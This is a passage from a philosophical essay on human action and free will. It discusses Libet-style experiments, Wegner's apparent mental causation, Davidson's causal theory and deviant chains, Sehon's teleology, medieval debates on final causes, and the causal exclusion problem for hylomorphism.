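In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the readiness potential. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down a little at random. They suggested that being told to move at some point gives this activity a weak upward push, and that the wrist flexes whenever the total happens to cross a threshold. If so, when researchers average 40 recordings aligned at the moment of movement, every recording ends at the threshold, because reaching it is what produced the movement. Just before that, most recordings are slightly below the threshold,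 and a few seconds earlier they could be at almost any level. The average therefore climbs smoothly toward the movement, although nothing in particular happened in any single trial when the climb began.

Similarly, if someone averaged the river levels recorded in the week before each of 40 floods, the average would rise toward the flood. Nobody would conclude that the floods were already bound to happen several days ahead.

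Libet and colleagues had anticipated a model like this. They replied that some bias in the random activity would have to set in when the averaged potential began, so the brain would still be starting the process before the person was aware of it. On Schurger's model this is a mistake, because the start of the climb reflects how long the drift tends to keep going in one direction, not the onset of anything. The upward push comes from the task, which the student knew about before the trial began.

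The model removes the main reason for thinking that the brain has already decided half a second before the movement. On this model, the nearest thing to a decision is the threshold crossing, which comes shortly before the movement and perhaps at about the time when people report the urge. But the model does not show that being aware of wanting to move helps cause the movement, since the crossing could cause both.

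Later experimenters have claimed much longer intervals. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues found brain activity up to ten seconds before people were aware of an urge to press a button, and this activity helped predict whether they would press the left button or the right. According to the philosopher Alfred Mele, such predictions are only about 60 percent accurate, while guessing would be right half the time. He thinks the activity is at best a slight bias toward one button, which the person need not act on.

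Flexing a wrist for no reason is also an odd model for the decisions people care about. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. In some trials the choice determined which charity would receive real money, while in others it made no difference. They found a readiness potential before the choices that made no difference but not before the ones that did. The study was small, and other brain activity may well precede serious choices. But if the result holds up, the readiness potential is not a general sign that someone is making a decision.

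### What the students had already agreed to

Thomists have a more basic objection, which would apply even if Libet and colleagues were right about the timing. *Freeing the Will from Neurophilosophy* starts from Aquinas's distinction between human actions, which people rationally control, and the other things that human beings do or undergo. An urge that comes out of nowhere is outside a person's control, like a sneeze or a stomach ache, and Aquinas would have called it a passion. So the experimenters, who timed when the students felt an urge, were not timing a choice. The article attributes this mistake to the causal theory of action, which it says led them to expect a conscious mental event before every voluntary movement. But people speak whole sentences voluntarily without noticing a separate act of will before each word.

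Ramelow (2023), in *Delimiting Freedom*, locates the students' choice in their decision to take part, which they could think over and give reasons for. They then left the exact timing to their brains, as they had agreed to do. Ramelow compares this to getting out of bed. A person decides to get up, lies there for a while, and then finds himself standing without quite knowing how it happened. Something in his blood pressure or brain may have triggered the movement, but he got up because he had decided to. Similarly, a tennis player leaves each stroke to trained reflexes, since she would miss the ball if she had to decide on every twitch, and nobody thinks she is playing against her will.

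Ramelow also argues that a free choice requires knowing what one is choosing, and that the instructions excluded this. He imagines a person choosing between two sealed envelopes, one containing a cheque for over a million dollars and the other a death sentence. Someone who picked the death sentence would protest that he had not chosen to die. Nobody forced the envelope on him, but he did not know what he was choosing. Libet's students had to move without planning, and nothing they could have known would have made one moment better than another. Ramelow concludes that the experiment did not test free will.

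The central point of this reply seems right. If one of the students were asked why he flexed his wrist, the true answer would be that he was taking part in an experiment and had agreed to flex it from time to time. He knew that this was his purpose, and he had formed it well before any readiness potential. If he were then asked why he flexed at that moment and not a second later, he could only say that there was no particular reason. The experimenters measured the lead-up to his choice of moment, which had no purpose of its own.

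But the Thomists go further than they need to. The urge may have come over the student, but he could let it pass, as some students did. The flexing was therefore a voluntary action, though a trivial one, by the article's own standard of rational control over starting, continuing and stopping.

Moving the choice back to the day the student signed up also does little to answer someone who thinks that unconscious brain processes settle everything. Nobody recorded the student's brain that day, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether that decision had unconscious causes.

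The article adds that the experimenters never controlled for the students' standing intention to follow the instructions, which might itself have caused the readiness potential. This criticism is fair, and it fits fairly well with Schurger's model, where the task supplies the upward push. Yet the article offers it while attacking the causal theory of action, and reductionists can use this reply to Libet as well as Thomists can, since a defender of the causal theory would welcome the suggestion that a prior intention may have caused the brain activity that led to the movement.

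### Feeling that one did it

Other experimenters have asked whether people can tell that they are the ones acting. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, proposed that the feeling of willing an act comes from an inference. People feel that they did something when they thought of it just beforehand, the thought matched what happened, and no other cause was apparent. They ask the reader to imagine someone who looks at a tree on a windless day and thinks that a certain branch is about to move. If the branch moved whenever he had this thought, he would begin to feel that he was moving it. They say that we are in this position with our own arms and legs.

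Nahmias (2005) points out that the theory borrows from Hume's account of how people perceive causes in general, and that the inference is supposed to be unconscious. An unconscious inference would avoid Schueler's regress.

To test the theory, Wegner and Wheatley sat each of 51 students opposite an accomplice posing as another student. The two rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys. Every half minute or so they heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student also heard words through headphones, such as "swan". On four trials the accomplice had secret instructions to stop the cursor on the object the student heard named. The student heard the word 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

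After each stop, the student marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". On average, students rated forced stops 52 percent intended and stops that the accomplice left to them 56 percent, which is hardly different. They rated forced stops as more intended when they had heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. Hearing a word did not draw students toward the object when the accomplice was not steering, so they had probably not helped to make the forced stops.

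The design does not quite support Wegner and Wheatley's description of the students as feeling that they had willed an action when they had done nothing. The students had moved the mouse jointly with someone else, had been told to stop when they heard music, and usually did stop during the music. They intended to stop at about that time, but they did not pick the swan. The scale also had no mark for "I had nothing to do with it". Its lowest answer was that they had allowed the stop. A rating of 52 percent from someone who had been sharing a mouse for half an hour might be a reasonable answer to a confusing question.

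The statistical evidence is also weak. The accomplice often could not produce the stop, so each of the four timings had valid data from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had valid data for all four. The effect of timing was only just statistically significant.

It is easier to believe that people make the opposite error and attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Valerie Fuller had an accomplice rest her fingers on top of a student's, and asked the student to sense her tiny muscle movements and press keys to answer simple yes-or-no questions for her. The accomplice never heard the questions. The students pressed the right key 87 percent of the time, but credited her with 37 percent of the influence. Some well-meaning helpers have made the same mistake while holding the hands of people with communication disorders at a keyboard, typing whole messages that they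 sincerely believed came from the other person. Users of dowsing rods and Ouija boards seem to make a similar mistake.

The typists were doing something quite complicated, since random movements would not answer 87 percent of the questions correctly. So it seems that people can act with some skill toward a result without feeling that they are the ones doing it, and that this feeling is not a reliable guide to whether they are. This should worry defenders of purposes who rest their case on the feeling. It is less of a problem for those who agree with Rödl that an agent's knowledge does not feel like anything, although they still need to explain what the typists knew.

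Wegner and Wheatley conclude that the real causes of behaviour are never present in consciousness, which is far more than one experiment with a computer mouse could establish. They also allow that conscious thoughts may have deep and important causal connections to what people do, and that the feeling of will is sometimes a good sign of such a connection. In a later summary, *The mind's best trick*, Wegner says only that the experience of conscious will *might* not be a direct perception of thought causing action. That weaker claim is believable and compatible with people having purposes and acting on them.

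### Seeing purposes where there are none

People also see purposes in things that have none. In the 1990s, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. After the researchers removed the barrier, the babies looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, as if they had expected it to take the shortest way to its goal.

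Deborah Kelemen asked schoolchildren and adults why some rocks are pointy. The children tended to prefer the explanation that the rocks were pointy so that animals could scratch themselves on them, whereas the adults preferred the explanation that bits of material had built up over time.

Huoranszki cites Gergely and Csibra's research to support the view that children understand behaviour by its goals before they attribute thoughts and wishes to anyone. This fits his view that a spider can act for an end without representing it. But the research is evidence about the order in which children acquire ideas, and the things those ideas are about need not depend on one another in that order. Kelemen's findings about rocks are not much of a problem for Aristotelians either. When Aquinas said that natural things act for ends, he meant that each tends toward effects of its own, not that rocks exist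 so that animals can scratch themselves.

An eliminativist could argue that people see purposes even in circles and rocks, and that when they explain their own behaviour, they often make up a purpose on the spot and believe it. Wegner and Wheatley even describe the experience of will as treating oneself, like other people, as an agent with beliefs and desires. So perhaps the purposes people find in themselves are no more real than those they see in circles and rocks. Frederick used the possibility of such mistakes to argue that nobody's sense of purpose is beyond question. The experiments make that harder to deny, because they show that a person can fluently and sincerely give a reason she never had.

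But the researchers could identify those mistakes only by relying on purposes that they did not question. Johansson and colleagues knew that an explanation was false because they had seen which face the participant chose. Libet and colleagues needed students who were trying to follow instructions and report honestly. An eliminativist may reply that talk of purposes is only a manner of speaking, and that one could describe every experiment as a series of movements, sounds and brain events. In these terms, the participant's finger pointed to the left-hand photograph, and then her mouth made sounds that fitted the right-hand one. The results are consistent with that description but do not favour it, because someone who thinks that people have purposes, and are only moderately good at reporting them, would expect the same results.

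## Whether prior causes can explain what an action is for

Klima imagines a Mr Smith who is on his roof at midnight in his pajamas. Smith makes the same movements whether he is sleepwalking or chasing his wife's lover, but it makes sense to ask what he is up there for only if he is awake. In another version, a hypnotist has sent him up. Smith still has no purpose of his own, but the hypnotist does, and he will have to account for it when the police investigate Smith's fall.

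Most philosophers of action think prior causes set the waking Smith apart. His legs move because he wants to catch the man and believes the man is on the roof. On this view, acting for a purpose is just a matter of having the right sort of cause. Their opponents think someone could know everything that led up to a movement and still not know what it was for.

### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* made the causal theory of action orthodox. Many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that explaining Gilbert's kneeling by his decision to propose to Gertrude does not give a cause of it.

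In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) interprets Davidson as claiming that the reason that explains an action consists of a desire for something and a belief that the action will achieve it, and that this desire and belief cause the action. So if Bob does a headstand to impress Sally, his desire to impress her and his belief that a headstand will do so cause him to do it.

The best argument for the causal claim is that people have reasons they do not act on. Alfred Mele, a leading defender of the theory, gives the example of Al, who has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning. It suits his schedule, and it would pay back his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing hers at dawn. Either reason would justify mowing, but suppose Al does it only for revenge. His movements, beliefs and desires may be the same as if he had done it only for convenience. Davidson's answer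 is that Al mows for revenge if the desire for revenge caused him to mow and the convenience did not. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, calls this Davidson's "master argument". The guide *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* points out that the argument's force depends on there being no other good answer.

Löhrer thinks Davidson claims more than his theory can support. Davidson held that causes fall under laws, that those laws can be stated only in the vocabulary of physics, and that we can know that a mental event is a physical event without knowing which one. If so, the theory guarantees that some physical event made Al mow, but it does not help anyone find out whether that event was his wish for revenge. A causalist can reply that how we find out why Al mowed is a separate question from what makes the answer true. A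 doctor may be unable to tell which of two drugs cured a patient and still be sure that one of them did.

Löhrer accepts that distinction but says that it helps his own side just as much. On his account, Al's directing his mowing at revenge makes it true that he mowed for revenge. Löhrer calls the result a stalemate, which seems generous to his side. His explanation comes close to repeating what needed explaining, whereas the causalist connects it with causation, which everyone already believes in. The causal theory also makes it unsurprising that people often do what they have reason to do. If reasons had no influence on what happens, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that people so often mow their lawns when they have a reason to.

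### The climber who let go

Davidson supplied the best-known problem for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

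Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Causalists exclude it by requiring the desire and belief to cause the movement "in the right way", but it is difficult to say what the right way is without mentioning purposes. Requiring the result to match the desire does not help, because it did in the climber's case. Causalists also cannot require that nothing come between the desire and the movement, because nerves have to fire and muscles have to contract before anyone moves.

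Mele made one of the most careful attempts. He imagines "Promethean agents", whose brains distinguish motor commands that come straight from an intention from those produced by an attack of nerves, and pass only the former to the muscles. A Promethean climber would feel the same horror and keep hold of the rope. Löhrer objects that this rules out too much, because nervousness often helps. A runner may do her best only because her intention to do so has excited her, and she is still acting intentionally. Mele could reasonably answer that the excitement makes her run faster while her intention still guides her round the track, whereas nothing guided the climber's fingers.

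Perhaps a movement is caused in the right way when the agent remains in control of it. Christopher Peacocke required the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. The climber fails this test because his fingers slackened without regard to how he might have wanted the other man to fall. But suppose that a neurologist reads a patient's intentions and stimulates the patient's muscles to match them. The patient's arm now responds perfectly to his intentions, yet the neurologist seems to be the one moving it. Peacocke therefore added that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions, and critics replied that this was an arbitrary way to exclude awkward cases. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, prefers to abandon the causal theory and start from control, using Harry Frankfurt's idea that agents guide their movements.

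Löhrer thinks the problem lies in the word "right". One event either causes another or doesn't, and a causal chain can be deviant only relative to a course that someone intended or expected. A landslide that nobody intended or expected to take a particular path cannot take the wrong one. If calling the climber's case deviant just means that he let go, but not in order to drop the man, the causal theory is circular.

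But the same problem arises with seeing. A person sees a tree only if the tree causes her experience in the right way. If it falls on her head and makes her hallucinate a tree, she has not seen it. Philosophers have had great difficulty defining the right way, but few have concluded that seeing is not a causal process. The climber's case shows that causalists have not yet defined intentional action, but not that they are wrong about what it consists in. Davidson thought it was futile to try to define the right way in causal terms, yet he still believed that reasons are causes.

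### Being no accident

Huoranszki argues that no list of prior causes could explain what an action is for. If someone does something intentionally, he says, it cannot be a mere accident. In one sense an event is no accident if earlier events made it happen, but in that sense the climber's letting go was no accident either. According to Huoranszki, an intentional action is no accident because it happens for the sake of an end.

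He takes the idea from Aristotle's story of a creditor who goes to the market to sell tickets and happens to meet a man who owes her money, which he pays on the spot. She had long wanted the money back, and going to the market got it for her, but only by accident, because she had not gone there for it. A causalist can easily explain this, because her desire to sell tickets, not her desire for the money, caused her to go. So Davidson, too, can say that she did not go there to collect the debt.

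Huoranszki's next example is a neurologist tapping a patient's knee. He insists that the patient moves his own leg, since the neurologist wants to know whether *he* will move it, not whether she can shift it by hitting it hard enough. So someone can cause his own movement without acting intentionally. Suppose the patient also knows what the test is for and hopes that his leg will rise. He gets what he hoped for by moving his leg, but he still does not move it on purpose, which would have spoiled the test. However, the tap causes this movement, and the hope plays no part. The example would challenge Davidson only if the hope itself caused the kick, perhaps by making the patient so tense that his leg jumped. The patient would then be in the same position as the climber, and the example would add nothing to Davidson's own.

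Huoranszki argues against the view, held by some philosophers, that a movement is intentional if an act of will caused it. Acts of will have many effects, including a faster pulse and trembling hands, and only some of these are actions. It doesn't help to say that the actions are the effects the person willed, because nobody can will that a table be on the other side of the room, unless she can do magic. She can only will *to move* the table, which is to will an intentional action. So the theory explains intentional action by acts of will that can't be described without mentioning intentional action.

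Davidson's original theory is less vulnerable to this argument because it does not posit acts of will. The mover's desire is about a table, which she wants to be by the window. But she also has to believe that she can get it there by pushing it, and pushing a table is itself something people do on purpose. To avoid the circle, a causalist has to describe that belief in terms of arms and pressure alone, and it is not obvious that people have such beliefs.

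Huoranszki has a problem of his own, because acting for an end is apparently not sufficient for acting intentionally. A heart beats to supply the body with oxygen and a runner sweats to cool down, but neither is intentional. He answers that anyone who does something intentionally is also *trying* to do it, and the runner is not trying to sweat. When someone presses a key to save a document, pressing the key is trying to save it. Trying, in his sense, is not usually an inner effort that comes before the movement. People seldom say that they tried to do something easy, but it is still true that they tried, just as it is true that a man sitting on his bed *can* sit on it, though people seldom say so.

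The appeal to trying classifies the examples correctly, but trying is so close to acting on purpose that it explains little. A causalist will ask why pressing the key is a case of trying and sweating is not, and will suspect that the difference is that an intention caused only the key press. Huoranszki can reply with his example of a spider, which tries to spin a web without picturing it beforehand. The example is a fair reason to doubt that trying always starts with an intention, but it does not explain what trying is.

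### Sehon's alternative

Scott Sehon does not analyse acting for a purpose in other terms, because he thinks it does not consist in anything else. *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon 2008) describes explanations of action as "irreducibly teleological in form". On this view, we explain why Bob went to the store by naming the state of affairs at which he was directing his behaviour, which was having milk. As Metapsychology's review of his later book *Free Will and Action Explanation* makes clear, Sehon does not deny that Bob's going had causes. He thinks we are not talking about those causes when we say that Bob went in order to get milk.

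On this account, one discovers a person's purpose by working out which purpose would make the most sense of her. Löhrer, who has written with Sehon, quotes two rules. One should look for a goal that the behaviour is the best way to achieve, and for the most valuable goal that it could achieve, in both cases given the agent's situation and her other beliefs and aims. One must also draw on what one already knows about her. Suppose Sally presses a key and deletes the philosophy paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key is an excellent way to delete the paper, and deleting it may be the most valuable thing she could do with that key. But anyone who knows how much she cares about the paper will conclude that she made a mistake, because otherwise they would have to revise most of their beliefs about her.

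A person's purpose also has consequences for what they would have done in other circumstances. If Löhrer goes to a café to meet his friends, then, other things being equal, he would have gone to the cinema if he had needed to go there to meet them. This gives Sehon a reply to Davidson's argument. Suppose Bob drives to a gas station where he could buy both gas and a soda. If he would have stayed at home had someone offered to deliver the gas, but would have gone anyway had someone offered to deliver the soda, then he went for the gas. Sehon can treat the climber the same way. If the climber had needed to untie a knot to drop his companion, he would presumably have gone on trembling and left the knot alone.

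The gas station example comes from an undated critique, *Refutation of: Scott Sehon's The Irreducible Teleological Explanation*, which objects that we cannot know what Bob would have done unless we already know why he went. This objection is hasty, since Bob's friends may have seen what he does when he has a full tank. A related objection is stronger.

### Mele's Martians

In a review of Sehon's later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer imagines that Joe turns up his radio, either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. If he would have turned it up even with his wife out shopping, that seems to be evidence that he was trying to scare the cat. But Joe may have wanted to annoy his wife, with scaring the cat as a second reason that would have moved him only in her absence. Facts about what Joe would have done therefore do not settle why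 he did what he did. Sehon replies that what Joe would have done depends on the goal at which he was directing his behaviour, not the other way round, and that his directing it at that goal is a fact that rests on nothing more basic.

Mele argues that behaviour can fit a person's goals without being that person's action. In his example, Norm intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse his body, and then give his muscles the electric jolts needed to take him up the ladder. If he shows any sign of changing his mind, they will give him back control of his body. The climb makes sense given Norm's aims, and it would have gone differently if his aims had been different, so Sehon seems bound to say that Norm climbs the ladder on purpose. According to Mele, Norm is not acting at all, because the Martians control his body.

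Sehon accepts that Norm is acting. He says we would hold Norm fully responsible if Norm had been about to shoot someone and the Martians had moved his trigger finger. Sehon adds the case of Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors install a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then makes it move just as she planned. Sehon thinks nobody would treat these movements differently from her other movements. The reviewer disagrees, and thinks someone whose whole body worked this way would form intentions while the computer did the moving.

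The reviewer also proposed a version in which the Martians step in before Norm has any thought of climbing. Sehon agrees that Norm does not act in this case, because Norm would be baffled to find himself on a ladder, and so we cannot make good sense of him by saying that he is there to fetch his hat. The reviewer replies that people often surprise themselves. While deep in thought about Sehon's book, the reviewer once followed the smell of fresh cookies to the stove and was amazed to be there.

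In another variation, Norm wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and the Martians take over before he has chosen which to do. The climb now fits one of his desires, so Sehon should apparently say that Norm is acting. But it is hard to believe that merely adding a desire, which the Martians ignore, makes Norm an agent.

These cases favour the causalist more than Sehon allows. When Norm has formed his intention, the Martians read it and move his legs accordingly, so his intention still leads to the climb. When they step in before he has thought about climbing or made up his mind, no decision of his leads to it. It is tempting to say that Norm climbs the ladder when this causal connection is present, but not when it is absent, even though Sehon holds that causes are irrelevant.

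Mele also faces a problem. He thinks that Norm is not acting even when the Martians carry out his intention, so he has to say that the intention reaches Norm's legs "in the wrong way", a phrase nobody has managed to define. In an earlier article in German, *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen* (2006), Löhrer saw this kind of stalemate, in which causalists have no causal account of deviance and their opponents have trouble with counterfactual situations. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, offers a position between the two. He thinks that many everyday explanations of action are causal, but in a different sense from the one that physical scientists use.

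### A cause that does not exist yet

If Huoranszki and Sehon are right, we can explain Mr Smith's climb by its end, catching his wife's lover. But Smith has not caught the man yet and may never do so, and it is unclear how something that hasn't happened can explain anything.

Klima has an imaginary naturalist pose this old objection as a dilemma. The end is either the future result or a present representation of that result in Smith's mind. If it is the future result, a later event causes an earlier one. If it is a representation, it might be an imaginary object, but those cannot cause anything. It might be a purely spiritual act, but nobody has discovered how spiritual energy converts into mass. Or it might be a state of Smith's body, which physiologists can study like any other bodily state, without a special theory of ends.

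Aquinas replies that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's intention. Robert Pasnau, in an essay in Perler (2001), *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*, argues that Aquinas takes the end itself to be a cause, although it contributes through the agent's thought of it. The reply sounds as if the thought were the final cause, since Smith's *thought* of catching the man gets him up the ladder and already exists, but according to Pasnau, Aquinas never says this.

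Spinoza complained that believers in final causes turn nature upside down by treating effects as causes. If a stone falls off a roof and kills a man, they make the man's death a cause of the stone's fall. Jonathan Bennett, a modern commentator, thought that if Spinoza was only denying that future events bring about present ones, this was "a noisy assault on a minuscule target". So he searched the rest of the *Ethics* for an argument that even our present thoughts about the future do not explain what we do. Pasnau replies that the target looks small only today, because late medieval philosophers widely agreed that a future thing could be a cause now. Even William of Ockham, who was famously reluctant to believe in more things than he had to, agreed.

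Many of them followed the Persian philosopher Avicenna. When you set out to meet a friend, he would say, the meeting does not yet exist in the world, but it exists in your mind, and as it exists there it makes you set out. Avicenna believed that a thing in the world and the same thing in the mind share a form, so in a sense the meeting itself is already in your mind, and not just a thought about it.

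Ockham objected that this gets people's desires wrong. A man who walks for his health wants to be healthy; he does not love health as it exists in his mind. Ockham concluded that because the man loves health, it moves him even though it does not exist yet. He answered the objection that what does not exist cannot cause anything by saying that this is false of things that someone loves or desires. He compared being moved by a thing to thinking about it, since we can think about Homer even though Homer does not exist.

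John Buridan, a younger contemporary of Ockham's, agreed that everybody explains actions by their ends. An old woman asked why she is going to church or to the market will say that it is to hear mass or to buy a tunic. But Buridan assumed that an effect has to depend on its cause, and a doctor's efforts to heal Socrates depend on the doctor's wanting to heal him, not on Socrates' recovery, which may be impossible. So if someone asks why you are going to church, you should say that you want to hear mass. The desire for the end causes the action and, as a cause should, comes before it. Buridan made an exception for God and for the person for whose sake something is done, because they already exist, as a man who builds a house for himself exists before the house does.

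Buridan seems to have the stronger case, and Pasnau agrees. Thinking about Homer does not require anything of Homer, but if health causes a walk, the walk has to depend on health somehow. Yet the walker would have gone even if he had been bound to stay ill. Pasnau suggests that a defender of final causes could say that the doctor acts because of health in general, an ideal that she grasps, and not because of the recovery of Socrates in particular. An ideal has no date, so it cannot come too late to be a cause. But this requires believing in ideals that exist apart from healthy people and from thoughts about health, and Pasnau is not sure that the result justifies that commitment.

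Buridan's account of ordinary actions is nearly the same as the causal theory of action, which came six hundred years later, so it faces the same problem with the climber. The climber wanted to be rid of his companion, and this desire led to the companion's fall. Buridan needs a way to avoid saying that the climber let go in order to be rid of him.

Klima avoids the dilemma differently. He says that efficient causes must exist to do anything, but that ends do not work the same way, so this requirement need not apply to them. A result of Smith's climb is its end only because Smith intended it. This removes the difficulty about time, but "cause" then means little more than an answer to the question "Why?", and a causalist can agree that ends are causes in that sense.

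### Agents and the rest of nature

If causalists never solve the problem of the climber, some philosophers will conclude that purposes are irreducible. But the problem arises only because what a person does differs from what merely happens to him, and nobody has to explain that difference for a match or a river.

Klima says much the same. A circuit breaker trips when there is an overload, and someone who understands the mechanism knows why it tripped. She can still ask what good it does to cut off the power, and the answer is that the electrician wanted to prevent a fire. Because the purpose is the electrician's, Klima thinks that a physical explanation of a natural event can be complete, and will leave someone unsatisfied only if they believe that all of nature serves some intelligent purpose. The example of the man on the roof gives them no reason to believe this.

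Ockham believed on faith that all of nature pursues an end, but he denied that anyone could prove it. He thought someone relying on reason alone would say there is no point in asking what fire is for, because fire always does the same thing in the same conditions. We can tell that people act for ends because a person may do one thing or another in exactly the same conditions, depending on what she wants. This assumes a strong kind of free will, which a determinist would reject. Even Buridan, who thought that God directs everything, held that swallows build nests because of their inner nature, the seasons and God. On his view, we say they do it for the sake of their young because the real explanation is so hard to find.

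Huoranszki draws the line more broadly, to include spiders and bees as well as people, but his claim too is about action, not about nature in general. Traditional natural lawyers need ends that human beings have by nature, whatever they intend, and none of these arguments about action can show that such ends exist.

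## Whether agents and actions need forms

Everyone in the dispute about Mr Smith assumed that he exists and that he climbs onto the roof. Aristotelians think these assumptions need a defence. A person consists of cells and molecules, and if their movements account for everything that happens when a body goes up a ladder, it is hard to see what is left for the person to do. Many Aristotelians conclude that a person needs a substantial form, which makes him one thing with powers of his own. Some also claim that each action has a form, which makes it the action it is. The two claims are independent, although both belong to hylomorphism, the view that things are composed of matter and form.

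Suppose that Ruth carries her neighbour's shopping up three flights of stairs because she wants to help him.

### The exclusion argument

The threat to Ruth comes from the causal exclusion problem, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim did most to develop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as a clash between four principles, each plausible alone. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

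1. Ruth's wish to help causes her arm to lift the bag.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, one that is enough to bring it about. The lifting is a physical event, so signals in Ruth's nerves and muscles were enough for it.
3. Ruth's wish is not the same thing as those signals.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent processes happen to converge on it, as when a lit match and a bolt of lightning both set fire to a house.
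5. Ruth's wish depends on her brain, so it is not an independent process.
6. The signals therefore leave nothing for the wish to do, and the first step is false.

The conservation laws are the main support for the second step. Descartes thought that a mind could change the direction of a moving body without changing its speed. Leibniz replied that the total momentum of interacting bodies, which includes direction, stays the same, and that minds therefore cannot affect the physical world. Neuroscientists' success in tracing behaviour to the brain also supports this step. For the third step, philosophers point out that a human being and a shark can both be hungry for fish even though different things are happening in their brains.

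If the conclusion is true, Ruth would seem to be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* calls a "mere passive observer" of her body. Reductionists avoid this conclusion by denying the third step. If her wish is a process in her brain, there is only one cause.

Hylomorphists think the problem extends beyond wishes. Palla (2015) argues in *Thomas Aquinas and two problems for free choice* that an agent has to act from an internal principle of motion and change. If fundamental physics can fully explain human action, he says, people and animals have no such principle and are merely collections of interacting materials. Their parts would then produce all their behavior, and nobody would act.

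This inference moves too quickly from what the parts do to what the whole fails to do. A football team wins a match entirely through what its players do, but the team still wins. Palla could answer that Ruth differs from a team in how we assign blame. When a team cheats, we can ask which players did it, but when Ruth breaks a promise, it would be absurd to ask which of her neurons are guilty. That is a reason to want Ruth to be more of a unit than a team is, and hylomorphists offer two accounts of what makes her a unit.

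### Reasons and triggers

William Jaworski accepts the first three steps but disputes the fourth. He takes a form to be a structure, the way materials are organised. He notes that the squashed contents of a bag cannot think, feel or perceive, even if they could before they were squashed. In *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 1)*, a post on The Brains Blog, he says that thoughts and feelings "rationalize" actions, while events in the nervous system "trigger" the muscles. In his view, causes of different kinds do not compete. Faulty brakes and a drunk driver can both contribute to a car crash without either making the other redundant.

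The comparison with the crash does not answer Kim's argument. Bad brakes and drink can jointly cause the crash because neither was enough alone, but according to the second step of his argument, the nerve signals were enough on their own. Jaworski cannot deny this, because he holds that human behaviour never violates lower-level physical laws, and that an exact physical replica of Ruth in the same kind of surroundings would do the same kinds of things.

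Jaworski answers this objection in *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 2)* by arguing that a condition can necessitate something without explaining it. If God had arranged for minds and bodies to run in parallel, for example, a given brain state would always come with a given thought, but God's arrangement, not the brain state, would explain the thought. According to Jaworski, the signals in Ruth's nerves explain *how* her arm could lift the bag, and her wish explains *why* she lifted it.

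Jaworski is right that answers to different questions need not compete. But Kim was asking about causes, and a wish might be indispensable to our explanations without causing anything. João Pinheiro da Silva (2026), who is sympathetic to hylomorphism, presses this objection in *Hylomorphism and the causal closure of the physical*. He thinks Jaworski is trying to hold three incompatible claims: that the lowest level of physics determines everything, that wholes do not act on their parts, and that structures have irreducible powers.

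A better reason for rejecting the fourth step is that Ruth's wish depends on what is happening in her brain. The match and the lightning are rival causes because either could have burned the house down without the other, but her wish and her nerve signals are not independent in that way. The Internet Encyclopedia compares this dependence to a picture of the Mona Lisa from a dot-matrix printer. The dots determine the picture, and if a visitor smiles at it, we would not ask whether she smiled because of the picture or because of the dots. Kim himself allowed that we can accept several explanations of an event once we know how they are related.

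Kim would still want to know why the picture counts as a cause in addition to the dots. But someone who thinks it does can defend counting Ruth's wish as a cause in the same way, without mentioning forms. So even if Jaworski is right that reasons and triggers don't compete, it doesn't follow that Ruth needs a form in any sense beyond having well-organised parts.

### A form that changes the parts

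Medieval hylomorphists held the stronger view that a substantial form gives a thing's parts their existence and determines what those parts can do. Palla thinks only this view preserves the control over action that moral responsibility requires. He doubts that modern hylomorphists who accept that physics is complete can account for this control.

In *Quantum Action and Substance Causation*, Breidenbach and Sadasivan (2025) defend Aquinas's version. They grant that the microscopic parts of a thing have causal powers, but say that the parts exercise those powers as instruments of the whole. On this view, Ruth's muscles move the bag somewhat as a saw cuts wood in a carpenter's hands, so Ruth and her muscles are not rival causes. They also say that although no single water molecule is wet, the form of water makes the molecules wet together.

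The saw is a helpful comparison because the carpenter pushes it, which the saw can't do itself. Defenders of a substantial form have to say what the form does that the parts cannot. Wetness is a poor candidate because reductionists agree that a single molecule is not wet, and they explain the wetness of many molecules by the forces between them.

Breidenbach and Sadasivan's better candidate comes from quantum mechanics. Before anyone measures a particle, it has no definite position, only a range of possible ones with their probabilities, but measuring it yields one definite result. Measuring devices are made of particles too, so it is puzzling how they produce definite results if everything in them follows the same laws. Following the philosopher Robert Koons, Breidenbach and Sadasivan reply that a device is a substance with its own form, and that its contact with the particle produces the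 result. They assume a theory by the physicist Barbara Drossel and the cosmologist George Ellis, on which a particle settles into a definite state because it interacts with the heat in a large object nearby. If this is correct, the laws that govern particles in isolation do not determine where matter ends up, and the second step of Kim's argument is false for the smallest things.

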